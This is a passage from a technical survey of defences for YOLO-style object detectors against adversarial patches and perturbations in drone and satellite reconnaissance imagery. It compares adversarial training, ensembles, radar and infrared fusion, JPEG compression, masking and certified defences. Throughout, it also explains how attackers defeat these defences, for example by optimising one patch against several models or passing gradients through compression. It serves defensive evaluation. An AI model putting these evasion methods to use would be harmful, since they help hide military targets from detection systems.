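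The closest evidence for detectors is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on 780 side-street images from Du and colleagues' outdoor trial. They tried adversarial training by fine-tuning and found it highly unstable, with bad results in every setting, but omitted the figures for brevity. They blame a lack of data. Reconnaissance units could face the same shortage, since someone has to label images from each new camera, altitude and landscape by hand.

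Their own method, ARMOR, replaces the inner attack with something much cheaper. It pastes squares of random noise onto the cars during training and, in a second phase, blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, so that the detector learns to rely on the car itself. A third phase mixes in complete images again. The table gives the average confidence for cars in 63 test images, with a digital patch on each roof:

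| Training | No patch | Patch made on the original model | Patch made against this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| With noise squares | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| With noise squares and black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| All three phases | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The black backgrounds provided most of the protection against a patch made for the new model. On their own, they also caused many false detections, because that training phase included no images of ordinary ground, and average precision on clean images fell to 0.64. The third phase restored average precision to 1.00.

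Even with an average score of 0.62, the detector still misses some cars. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars would fall below the study's threshold of 0.50, but only about 3% would fall below YOLOv8's default of 0.25. The researchers also varied the attack to look for weaknesses, and the strongest version lowered the average to 0.48. That is still much higher than the 0.14 average for ordinary fine-tuning under the standard attack.

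The method also worked against a physical patch. When an attacker who did not know about the defence put a printed patch on a car's roof, average confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 after ordinary fine-tuning. In drone images of a car park, digital patches made against each model lowered confidence to 0.71 with ARMOR and 0.43 without it.

In a test with fast-moving model cars, motion blur lowered ARMOR's confidence on clean images to 0.65, while the ordinary model's confidence stayed at 0.95. Blur probably affects a detector more if it relies mainly on the car itself, which could matter for video from a moving drone.

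### Does robustness carry over to other attacks?

Adversarial training against one perturbation protects against others to some extent, mostly when the training attack is the stronger one. YOLOv3 trained on OSFD performed about as well under EBAD at 10 levels as it did with no attack. A model trained on Phantom Sponges scored 73.0% against Phantom Sponges but only 27.3% against OSFD. All these comparisons use attack images made before the adversarial training, so they probably overstate the trained models' robustness.

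Adversarial training appears less effective against newly made patches. After training, Lee and colleagues' detector was almost as vulnerable as before to new patches of the same size made by the same method. ARMOR did better when the placement changed. It was trained only with squares on the cars, but its average confidence was 0.78 when the patches lay on the ground around them. The black backgrounds may explain this, since they make the detector less dependent on a car's surroundings, much like the limits on context that Saha and colleagues tested. But those ground patches were made against the original model. The researchers did not make new ones against ARMOR, which would have taken over 600 times as much computing as a roof patch.

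None of these studies trained a detector on perturbations and then attacked it with patches, or the reverse, and there is little reason to expect training on one to give much protection against the other. A detector that withstands a change of 8 levels in every pixel may still fail when a tenth of the car's pixels change by 200 levels. One that has learned to ignore a square on the roof relies more on the bonnet and sides, which a perturbation also alters. An operator whose drones are likely to film patched vehicles would need to train the detector on patches at the size the camera will record, then test it with patches made to attack the trained model.

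## Ensembles and independent sensors

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one decision. If a patch hides a truck from one detector, another may still find it. Each member can be an ordinary model or an adversarially trained one. The benefit depends on how the software merges the models' bounding boxes and on how often the models miss the same objects.

### Matching and merging boxes

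Each detector returns its own list of boxes, so the software must first work out which boxes show the same object. Casado-García and Heras, in *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*, pool the boxes from all models and group those with the same class and an IoU above 0.5. The any-model rule reports a group if at least one model detected the object, the majority rule if more than half did, and the unanimous rule only if all did. NMS then keeps the most confident box in each group.

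Small objects are harder to match across models. If two models draw 10 × 10 pixel boxes around the same car but offset by 4 pixels, the IoU is only 0.43 and the software treats them as two objects. The any-model rule then reports the car twice. In an ensemble of three, the majority rule may not report it, although two models found it.

Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva (2019), in *Weighted boxes fusion*, average the matched boxes instead of picking one. Suppose two of three models detect a truck, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.60, and place its left edge at pixels 396 and 400. The merged edge is the average weighted by confidence:

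(0.80 × 396 + 0.60 × 400) / (0.80 + 0.60) = 397.7

Suppose two of three models detect a truck, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.60. The method of Solovyev and colleagues averages these to 0.70, then multiplies by 2/3 because only two of the three models found the truck, giving 0.47. If a patch then hides the truck from the more confident model, the merged confidence drops to 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.20. At a threshold of 0.25 the ensemble misses the truck, although one model still detects it with a confidence of 0.60. The method was designed to improve accuracy on clean images, and it is a poor defence against vanishing attacks unless the operator lowers the threshold.

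### Fewer misses, more false detections

Suppose an attack makes each of two models miss 40% of objects. If their errors are independent, the any-model rule, which reports an object when either model detects it, misses 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of objects. If both models always miss the same objects, the rule still misses 40%.

False detections add up under the same rule. If each model raises a false alarm in 5% of images, independently of the other, at least one of them does so in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. In a satellite scene of 400 tiles, the number of tiles with a false alarm rises from 20 to 39. The table extends the calculation to other rules, again with independent errors:

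| Models and rule | Objects missed | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 40% | 5% |
| Two, any model | 16% | 9.75% |
| Two, both must agree | 64% | at most 0.25% |
| Three, any model | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| Three, majority | 35.2% | at most 0.7% |

The majority rule barely reduces misses here, and it increases them once an attack makes each model miss more than half the objects. If three models each independently miss 60% of objects, the majority rule misses 64.8%.

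Casado-García and Heras measured the same trade-off on clean microscope images of leaf pores. They ran one YOLO model on nine altered versions of each image, such as flipped or recoloured copies, and merged the results. The any-model rule cut missed pores from 1,239 to 836 but raised false detections from 2,341 to 3,600. The majority rule cut false detections to 1,551 but raised missed pores to 1,330.

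Extra false detections are a bigger problem where targets are rare. *Ensemble Learning techniques for object detection in high-resolution satellite images* (Vilhelm, Limbert and colleagues, 2022) describes a search of 608 km² of desert at 0.3 m per pixel, with about four vehicles per square kilometre. A single model found 92% of the vehicles and produced 15 false detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a scene 3 km on a side would have about 36 vehicles and 135 false detections, and adding a second model of the same quality under the any-model rule could almost double the number of false detections.

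To reduce false detections, Vilhelm and colleagues combined the predictions of five versions of the model saved during training. This removed 31% of the false detections without losing any recall. But they tested only clean images, on which most versions probably agree about a real vehicle, and an attack can make them disagree.

### Ten models that fail together

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an ensemble of ten variants of a small YOLO model for self-driving cars. A second network generates the variants from random numbers, so the system can use ten new ones for every frame. The table gives results under the any-model rule for a patch pasted digitally onto stop signs in COCO photographs. ASR here counts missed, mislabelled and badly located signs.

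| Detector | ASR | Clean mAP50 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.8% | 56.2% |
| Ten variants, no added diversity | 70.5% | 56.2% |
| Ten variants with more varied weights | 61.3% | 54.4% |
| Ten variants with shuffled pixels | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Ten variants with both | 19.5% | 42.4% |

If ten models each failed on 72.8% of signs independently, all ten would fail together on only 4%. The variants without added diversity all failed together on 70.5%, so they shared almost all their errors.

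To make the variants fail on different images, Wu and colleagues penalised similarity between their weights during training. They also shuffled the pixels within each 4 × 4 block, in a different order for each variant. Each variant learns to recognise objects in images shuffled in its own order, and the shuffling scrambles the patch. Shuffling would probably harm detection more in overhead images, where a car of 15 × 6 pixels covers only a few blocks.

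A more selective merging rule recovered most of the clean accuracy. It keeps confident boxes from any variant, but keeps a low-confidence box only if the variants disagree strongly about it. Wu and colleagues found that the variants tend to score a patched sign differently, while they give an ordinary false detection similar scores. After adding the original model's boxes, they reached a clean mAP50 of 54.1% with the ASR still at 19.5%. The rule measures disagreement in objectness scores, so a YOLOv8 version would have to use class scores instead.

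The full system needs 13 times as much computing as one model. On a small computer made for vehicles and robots, it ran at 5.4 frames per second instead of 66.9.

### Why several sizes of YOLOv8 are a weak choice

The YOLOv8 model sizes differ mainly in the number and width of their layers. They share the same basic design and loss, and usually the same training images, so attacks transfer easily between them.

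The MAR20 aircraft patches had an average ASR of about 79% on YOLOv8 and more than 65% after transfer to another YOLOv8 size. If those averages applied to one pair of models and the same aircraft, both models would fail on at least 79 + 65 − 100 = 44% of the aircraft, and possibly on 65%.

Most transfer studies report only each model's own failure rate, which is not enough to predict how often an ensemble will fail. In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025), one patch had an ASR of 42.0% on the medium YOLOv5 and 33.5% on the small one. The share of ships that both models miss could be anywhere from 0% to 33.5%. To measure it, an evaluator has to run both models on the same attacked images and count the objects that both miss.

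Adding a larger YOLOv8 to a smaller one may help an attacker, who could make the patch on the larger model. Bayer and colleagues tested 280 patches on 28 detectors and found that patches made on larger models transferred better. A transformer detector is probably a better partner, but *AdvSerial* found that patches made on one transferred well to YOLO models, so an attacker could use it to make the patch. A different architecture does not guarantee low transfer either. Pham and colleagues ran digital tests on YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and a Swin transformer, and report black-box success rates of up to 98%.

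### Mixing convolutional networks and transformers

An early test on remote-sensing images used classifiers instead of detectors. *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement of UAV-Oriented Automatic Image Recognition* (2023) describes an ensemble that averages the class probabilities of three convolutional networks and three transformers. The researchers digitally attacked one convolutional network, using six methods on four sets of optical and radar images. The ensemble kept the ASR below 30% in 15 of the 24 combinations of method and image set, and in 14 of 24 when they attacked one of the transformers instead.

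These attacks targeted one of the ensemble's six models, so they show how the ensemble performs against an attacker who knows about only that model. Even then, the ensemble did worse than the undefended transformer in one combination.

Rzayeva, Tazhibayeva and Wang (2025), in *Adversarially Resilient Multi-Label Object Detection*, combined YOLO12 with a vision transformer (ViT) and EfficientNetV2-L, a convolutional classifier. They used 13,556 forensic images with labels such as weapons, drugs and violence. The digital attack was ten steps of PGD:

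| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO12 | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 92.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT | 93.5% | 81.0% |
| Average of all three | 95.2% | 85.5% |

The ensemble beat its best member by 4.5 points under attack and by 1.7 points on clean images. The attack seems weak, since ten steps of PGD with a smaller budget made YOLOv4 almost useless on aerial images. The abstract reports no attack optimised against all three models together.

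The 85.5% is a classification accuracy, so it does not predict how many vehicles an ensemble of detectors would find under attack. Detectors, unlike classifiers, have to locate objects, and an ensemble of them has to match small boxes.

### Attacking every member at once

An attacker who knows the members can optimise one patch, p, against all of them:

minimise over p: E[ max Sₖ(p), over all models k ]

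Here Sₖ is model k's score for the object, and E is the same average as for a patch made on one model. The maximum is the score of the model that still detects the object best, which suits an attack on the any-model rule. Against a majority rule with three models, the attacker needs to fool only two and can ignore the hardest.

Each optimisation step now needs a pass through every model, so three similar models take about three times as much computing. A patch that takes 3.5 hours to optimise on one model, as in Bayer and colleagues' YOLOv10 tests, would take about 10.5 hours. The attacker does this computation once, while the defender has to run all three models on every image.

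*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares patches optimised on combinations of YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD, an older one-step detector. Using all three lowered mAP the most, but the researchers chose YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN because adding SSD made optimisation require much more computation.

Attacking several models at once is difficult partly because a pattern that lowers one model's score may raise another's. Wu and colleagues tested their defence against attackers who knew the whole system except the random numbers it would draw. A patch optimised on the original model alone had an attack success rate of 19.5% against the full defence. Adding two generated variants to the optimisation raised the rate to 25.7%, but with ten variants it fell to 15.3%.

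That drop doesn't necessarily favour the defender, because the ten-variant patch also worked on only 22.2% of signs against the undefended original model, which was one of its targets. Perhaps no patch of that size can beat so many models at once. Or the optimisation may have needed more steps or better settings, in which case a more patient attacker would do better.

### Radar and infrared beside visible light

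Every model in an ordinary ensemble receives the same photograph, including any patch in it. A second sensor can help because it measures a different property of the scene. For example, a paper patch on a truck's roof should barely change the truck's radar echo.

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested sensor fusion with data from an uncrewed boat off Plymouth. They fine-tuned YOLOv8n models for camera images, the radar display and a display of AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, position and size. Their software converts radar positions into positions in the camera image, then checks whether the sensors agree that a ship is there, where it is and how big it is.

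Each check raises or lowers the confidence by a fixed amount. If a false ship has a confidence of 0.50 and fails two checks worth 0.3 each, its confidence drops to zero.

The table gives the mean squared error in confidence. The correct confidence for a false ship is zero, so an error of 0.25 corresponds to a typical confidence of about 0.5.

| Attack | Without fusion | With fusion | Other defence |
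|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the camera image | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
| Perturbation | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
| One spoofed AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | – |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | – |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | – |

Fusion worked best when the attack affected only one sensor. The perturbations were designed to raise confidence in both radar and AIS contacts, and several spoofed contacts may have seemed to confirm one another. Fusion also took 0.28 seconds per image instead of 0.10.

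Every attack in the study tried to create a false ship, so the results don't cover hidden ones. Lowering confidence in contacts that only one sensor reports could even cause misses. A warship that has switched off its AIS would fail some checks, and trucks have no AIS. To find hidden vehicles, an operator would need to follow up radar contacts even when the camera model finds nothing, and accept more false alarms.

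Infrared is less independent of visible light than it seems. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, designed a single printed patch to fool detectors, including YOLOv8, in both kinds of image. It works because colours absorb different amounts of sunlight and so reach different temperatures:

T = (αG / εσ + T₀⁴)^¼

Here T is the surface temperature, α the share of sunlight absorbed (about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white), G the strength of the sunlight, ε how readily the surface gives off heat, σ a physical constant and T₀ the air temperature. The researchers photographed printed colours with both kinds of camera and trained a small network to predict each colour's infrared brightness, which let them optimise the colours for both images at once.

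In one study, patches 1.2 m square were placed on car roofs and filmed from drones, and the attack reportedly carried over to different scales, views and scenes. The infrared pattern should fade at night because, without sunlight, all its colours should reach the same temperature. *MEC-Patch* (2026) describes a patch that instead combines materials with different emissivities, which could remain visible in infrared without sunlight.

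If one network takes both the visible and infrared images as input, as in the detectors that Zhu and colleagues attacked, an attacker can calculate a single gradient through the whole system. If the system instead runs a separate detector on each image and merges the boxes afterwards, an operator can apply the any-model rule, so a vehicle hidden from the visible-light detector can still appear in the infrared results.

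### Checking several frames

Video gives a detector repeated chances to find the same vehicle. If an attack hid a truck in 40% of frames, independently from frame to frame, it would hide the truck in five frames in a row only 1% of the time. But successive frames at 30 per second look almost identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Views from different heights or angles are more useful. False alarms also add up over frames. If each frame had a 5% chance of a false alarm, five independent frames would contain at least one 23% of the time.

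Wu and colleagues use tracking to decide when to run their ensemble. A tracker predicts where each detected object should appear next. If an object vanishes without first shrinking or moving out of view, and stays missing for three frames, the system runs the extra models one at a time until one of them finds it again. This takes 3% more computing than a single model when there is no attack, and about five times as much under attack.

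In an outdoor test, a car drove towards a stop sign with a printed patch. The patch had no effect beyond 12 m, where the camera recorded too little of its detail, but hid the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 m. The tracking version of the defence cut the average attack success rate to 5.8%, while running the full ensemble of ten models on every frame cut it to 2.5%. In a separate trial with a wide-angle camera, where the sign looked smaller, the patch succeeded in 75.9% of cases without a defence, 34.5% with tracking and 31.0% with the full ensemble.

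A descending drone could benefit in the same way, because it may detect a truck from a height at which the patch is still too blurred to work. The tracker would then flag the truck's disappearance on the way down. But the method needs at least one earlier detection, so it fails if the truck is too small to detect from high up and the patch hides it lower down. A single satellite image provides no second frame, and the truck may have moved by the next pass.

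## Cleaning the image and detecting the patch

Operators can process each image before it reaches the detector. Unlike adversarial training or an ensemble, this does not require changing the detector's weights or adding more detectors. Compression or denoising may remove a perturbation. Software can also look for a patch's pattern, then cover it or alert an analyst.

### Compressing a perturbation away

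JPEG compression cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It stores the amount of each pattern rounded to a multiple of some step, with larger steps for fine patterns because people hardly notice changes in them. At quality 25 on the usual scale of 1 to 100, the steps in the standard table for brightness are about 20 to 30 for the coarsest patterns and about 200 for the finest.

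Changing every pixel in a block by 2 levels shifts the amount of any one pattern by at most 16. That is rarely enough to move a fine pattern's amount to the next multiple of 200, so rounding usually removes the change. The *AdvYOLO* attack used a budget of 20 levels on aerial images, which allows a shift of up to 160, and much of that can survive rounding.

One lesson in HEART's *DoD Tutorial* tests compression on drone images. HEART is a library of attacks and defences for testing AI models in US defence work. A PGD attack lowered the mAP of DETR, a transformer detector, to 0.085. Compressing the attacked images at quality 25 raised the mAP to 0.274, removed false "person" boxes, and let the detector again find cars and trucks it had missed.

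The attack was very weak, with a single step of about 2.5 levels, but the recovery was still far from complete. The code appears to score the boxes against the model's own confident detections on clean images, in which case a full recovery would bring mAP close to 1.

The test also wasn't adaptive, because the code calculates the perturbation on the undefended detector and compresses the image afterwards. According to the tutorial, gradients cannot pass back through the compression step. This is a limit of the software and does not protect an operator. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) describes how Shin and Song used a smooth approximation of JPEG to make perturbations that survived real compression. A simpler method is to compress the image normally but calculate the gradient as if the compression had changed nothing.

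Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, used that trick on an adversarially trained YOLOv8 model protected by FD-JPEG, a version of JPEG designed as a defence. The attack was a patch on people in ground-level photographs. Adding FD-JPEG lowered average precision from 66.3% to 58.7% on clean images and from 38.3% to 34.1% under attack.

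### Why a patch usually survives

A patch can change pixels by 100 levels or more, and a change of 100 can shift a JPEG coefficient by up to 800. Rounding the coefficient to a multiple of 200 preserves most of that shift. Printable patches also consist mostly of large blotches, which JPEG stores more accurately than fine detail. Zhang and colleagues give the same reason for doubting that denoising can remove patches.

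The HEART tutorial makes this point by switching from PGD to a patch, which it calls an adaptive attack. The argument is sound, but the tutorial doesn't demonstrate it. It reports no mAP for the patch, and the boxes in its last pictures come from running the undefended detector on the images without a patch.

JPEG compression disrupts some patches more easily. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a patch attack on a model that controls a robot from camera images. The attack mostly worked at JPEG quality 75 and above but almost always failed at quality 50. When the attacker included compression in the optimisation, success at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%. Compression therefore still helped against an attacker who knew about it, although the target was a robot-control model rather than an object detector.

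Compression is a practical defense to try on reconnaissance imagery, because YOLO models trained on aerial images lost little accuracy at quality settings down to 25 in tests by Adli and colleagues. It offers some protection against small perturbations from an attacker who doesn't expect it, but much less against other attackers.

### Denoising with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image into a smaller representation and rebuilds it. If it has learned only from clean images, it may rebuild the scene and leave out the perturbation. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, trained a very small one on COCO photographs of vehicles and placed it in front of YOLOv5. They tested it digitally on 999 images:

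| Images | mAP50–95 | mAP50 | mAP at an IoU of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 28.9% | 48.6% | 30.0% |
| With noise | 16.4% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| With noise, then the autoencoder | 17.0% | 30.8% | 16.0% |

The autoencoder recovered about 5% of the lost mAP50–95 and 14% of the lost mAP50. At the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75, it made the result slightly worse. Song and colleagues attribute this to lost detail, which makes it harder to place the edges of a box. The effect would probably be larger in overhead images, where an error of a few pixels sharply lowers the IoU for a small car.

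The noise should also be easier to remove than FGSM or PGD perturbations because it was not calculated from the detector's gradients. It was Perlin noise, a procedural pattern that graphics software uses for textures such as clouds. Song and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the autoencoder, or report results for clean images passed through it. An operator who cannot tell which images contain an attack would have to pass all of them through. A larger network might do better, but these figures give little reason to use this one to clean images for a reconnaissance detector.

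### Finding a patch and covering it

A masking defence works in four steps:

1. Measure how much each part of the image resembles a patch.
2. Mark the parts above a threshold as a mask.
3. Fill the mask with black, blur it or paint in a guess at what lies beneath.
4. Run the ordinary detector on the result.

The methods differ mainly in how they find the patch. LGS uses abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and Jedi uses areas of high entropy, meaning disordered pixel values. SAC and NAPGuard are networks trained on known patches, so they may miss unfamiliar patterns. *PAD* (2024) needs no examples of earlier attacks.

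Zhang and colleagues' own method, ASD, shows the arithmetic. It converts the image to grey values from 0 to 1, takes blocks of 2 × 2 pixels with the values a and b above c and d, and calculates differences such as

½ (b + d − a − c)

The size of the result is 0.8 for a block of sharp vertical stripes, with values of 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, and close to zero for smooth tarmac. ASD averages the result over 3 × 3 blocks and blurs any area where the average is above 0.17. It then repeats the calculation at coarser scales to catch larger blotches.

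Ordinary objects also have edges. A block on the edge between a dark car (brightness 0.3) and tarmac (0.7) has a value of 0.4. One such edge fills a third of the nine blocks, so the average is 0.13 and ASD does not blur the car. If the car is only 4 pixels wide, both of its edges can fall among the same nine blocks. The average then rises to 0.27, so ASD blurs the car.

To limit this damage, ASD also runs the detector on the untouched image and merges all the boxes. A small car without a patch therefore still appears in the output, but one with a patch may be missed because the patch hides it in the untouched image and the blur hides it in the others.

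### Eleven defences compared

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences under the same conditions. They made 94 patches using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, then pasted each patch onto people in ground-level photographs to produce 94,000 images. The detectors included YOLO versions from YOLOv2 to YOLOv7 and several other designs, but not YOLOv8.

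The table covers the nine defences without a formal guarantee. It gives average precision for detecting people, averaged over the detectors, and the lowest value for any detector and attack. The last column summarises how well the defences worked when the attacker knew about them.

| Defence | Looks for | Mean | Lowest | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – | – |
| NutNet | Areas unlike clean images | 76.5% | 55.8% | Weakened |
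| PAD | Areas that do not fit the scene | 76.1% | 41.0% | Largely held |
| NAPGuard | Known kinds of patch | 75.9% | 46.9% | Weakened |
| LGS | Abrupt pixel changes | 71.6% | 29.6% | Easily bypassed |
| Ad-YOLO | Known kinds of patch | 63.1% | 26.6% | Weakened |
| SAC | Known kinds of patch | 60.9% | 20.6% | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Disordered pixels | 58.9% | 19.0% | Largely held |
| Zmask | Unusually strong signals inside the network | 56.7% | 6.4% | Largely held |
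| DIFFender | Areas an image generator finds unlikely | 56.2% | 12.0% | Held better than NutNet |

No defence was all three of accurate, fast and hard to bypass. NutNet took 71 milliseconds per image but was less effective once the attacker knew about it. PAD did well in both tests but took about 30 seconds per image, so processing a satellite scene of 400 tiles would take more than three hours.

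The defences that withstood attack did so for different reasons. Jedi and Zmask look for properties that a patch seems to need to work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. PAD relies on a large segmentation model that makes useful gradients hard to obtain, and DIFFender relies on random numbers. PAD and DIFFender give weaker grounds for confidence, because an attacker could replace PAD's model with a simpler one when calculating gradients, or average over DIFFender's random numbers.

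Training on more varied patches helped. With SAC, average precision was originally 4.2% against AdvCloak, a patch missing from SAC's training data. Retraining SAC on the benchmark's images, which also lacked AdvCloak, raised average precision to 71.3%. With Ad-YOLO, it rose only from 18.3% to 22.4% against the same patch, so more varied training does not guarantee that a defence will recognise a new pattern.

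Zheng and colleagues also found that locating a patch more accurately doesn't necessarily make a defence more effective. Many papers measure how well the mask overlaps the patch. Against one attack, the overlap was 77% for NAPGuard and only 24% for PAD, yet average precision was 79% with NAPGuard and 74% with PAD. NAPGuard had the most accurate masks overall, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. A rough mask may remove enough of the patch to break the attack, and even an accurate mask still leaves the person partly covered.

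Rough masks can also cover real objects, however. In a trial with printed patches photographed from 3 to 9 m away, PAD performed worse than several other methods because it often misclassified people as patches. Evaluators should therefore count the objects that the detector finds after masking, in both clean and attacked images.

### YOLOv8 against an attacker who knows the defence

Zhang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on several of the same defences with YOLOv8. They had trained the model on perturbations and replaced its usual backbone with ResNet-50, so it isn't the YOLOv8 that most operators would download. These are digital results for people in the INRIA photographs:

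| Added to the trained YOLOv8 | Clean | Flat patch | Larger T-shirt patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.3% | 38.3% | 43.5% |
| SAC | 66.3% | 38.2% | 22.2% |
| Jedi | 49.3% | 43.7% | 25.9% |
| NAPGuard | 65.1% | 48.8% | 25.9% |
| LGS | 62.0% | 47.9% | 37.6% |
| ASD | 64.7% | 60.5% | 50.4% |

ASD did best against both patches. Jedi gained about 5 points against the flat patch but lost 17 on clean images, which makes it a poor choice for an operator who faces few attacks.

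Oddly, most defences in the last column seem to make the detector more vulnerable to the T-shirt patch, although SAC barely affects clean images. If a patch can evade SAC and lower average precision to 22.2%, it would probably work about as well without SAC. The undefended model's 43.5% may therefore come from an attack that had not reached its full strength. Alternatively, the patch may have caused SAC to mask people. Either way, ASD's 50.4% could fall under a better attack.

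Zhang and colleagues report that ASD beats earlier methods on YOLOv8 by 10.15 points, averaged over these two patches and two clothing patterns, but that figure is the gap to adversarial training alone. ASD averaged 57.8%, which is 4.7 points above the 53.1% for LGS, the best earlier masking method.

ASD also depends on the adversarial training, which handles the faint patterns that the mask misses. An attacker can print a pattern with so little contrast that no block passes the threshold of 0.17. This attack lowered average precision to 58.8% on an ordinary Faster R-CNN protected by ASD. With an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, average precision was 88.0% under the most effective of three adaptive attacks. The full method took 57 milliseconds per image instead of 23.

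### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a particular object, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, covers each side of each line in turn, and runs the detector on the rest, which takes 120 extra runs. The attacker cannot influence a run in which the whole patch is covered, so that run can still detect the object if enough of it is visible. In the main test, the proof covered one square patch of 1% of the image's pixels. With the YOLOR detector on COCO, it held for 41.5% of objects when the patch was far away but only 15.5% when the patch could lie on the object, and it guaranteed only a correctly labelled box touching some part of the object. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one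 point. The guarantee suits overhead images poorly, because 1% of a 640 × 640 tile is 4,096 pixels, more than a whole car of 80 × 32. The lines would also be about 20 pixels apart, so a 15-pixel car could lie between two of them, and each run in that direction would then cover either all of the car or none of it. A satellite scene of 400 tiles would need 48,400 runs instead of 400. Newer work such as *CertMask* (2025) reduces the number of masks but is for image classifiers and leaves patches of unknown size to future research.

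### Ad_YOLO+ and the patch as a class

Masking a patch can cover so much of an object that the detector still misses it. Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, avoid this by training the detector to report "patch" as an extra class while still reporting the object underneath. Their Ad_YOLO+ is a YOLOv5x model trained on COCO photographs and on drone images from VisDrone with patches pasted onto the objects. Unlike masking, this approach requires retraining the detector. It should also suit YOLOv8 because NMS there compares only boxes of the same class, so a "patch" box would not remove the "truck" box around it.

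In the main comparison, Ad_YOLO+ had an average precision of 71.4% for the attacked objects, against 8.8% for an ordinary YOLOv5s. Part of the difference may come from model size, since Ad_YOLO+ is based on YOLOv5x, which is much larger than YOLOv5s. Ad_YOLO+ also detected the patches with an average precision of 85.4%. It processed 18 frames per second on a desktop graphics card, too slow to handle every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video in real time.

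Two terms in the paper could mislead a buyer. Gu and colleagues call the attacks "adaptive" because the patch moves and resizes with the target, but they made the patches using ordinary YOLOv5 models, not Ad_YOLO+. They also report a "provable" accuracy of 74.6% but describe no procedure that would prove it, so the figure is best read as accuracy against the patches they tried. Ad_YOLO+ failed to detect patches made from other image collections, including COCO and ImageNet, and could also miss an adversary's new pattern.

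### When the patch gives the target away

Besides covering the patch, a reconnaissance unit can treat it as a reason to look closer, for example when a brightly patterned square appears on an apparently empty airfield.

In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) tested how visible such patches are by pasting ten published ones onto satellite images and training a YOLO-based model to find them. The model reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.999 out of 1. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, he concluded that if such patches are that easy to find, it hardly matters whether they confuse an aircraft detector.

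That test used the same ten patches for training and testing. A harder one used 24 new patches for vehicles in VisDrone, only ten of which appeared in the patch detector's training images. All of this was digital:

| What the model had to find | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Vehicles without patches | 0.55 |
| Vehicles with patches | 0.38 |
| Patches seen in training | 0.75 |
| Patches not seen in training | 0.64 |

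On average, the patches were easier to detect than the vehicles were without patches. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to detect.

The patch detector missed two black-and-white patches, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. One of them also hid vehicles better than any other patch in the study. Van Etten suspects the detector missed them because the training patches were in colour. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the ten training patches are labelled grey, and the detector found four other unseen grey patches with scores of 0.61 to 0.89. None of the 24 patches had been optimised to avoid the detector, and an attacker who did this would probably find more that it misses.

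At satellite resolution, a patch may be impossible to detect because an A0 sheet covers only a few pixels and looks much like a roof hatch or a crate. Patch detection is therefore most useful in drone images where the patch covers at least a few hundred pixels, which is also where patches are most dangerous.

Masks are riskier for small vehicles. If a mask extends 8 pixels beyond the patch on every side, it covers 45% of a car that measures 80 × 32 pixels and has an A0 sheet of 21 × 15 pixels on its roof. On a car of 15 × 6 pixels, the mask covers the whole car. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping the detections from the unmasked image and flagging any masked area for inspection.

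Solar panels, container yards, sports courts and runway markings can also cause false alarms, because they have the sharp, repeated edges that methods such as LGS and ASD detect. Tests on photographs of people do not measure how often these methods would mask such features.

### What an analyst can and cannot catch

People are good at noticing absurd output. In the HEART tutorial, the attacked detector labelled trucks and signs as snowboards and drew "person" boxes where nobody stood. An analyst who opens that image will distrust the detections at once. Someone watching video from a low-flying drone may also notice a garish square on a truck, or the truck itself, since most patches don't hide a vehicle from people.

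A perturbation of two levels per pixel is invisible, and a patch can look like clutter. A vanishing attack also leaves no strange bounding box for an operator to question. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) points out that drone systems rely on the detector to tell the operator about the objects they track.

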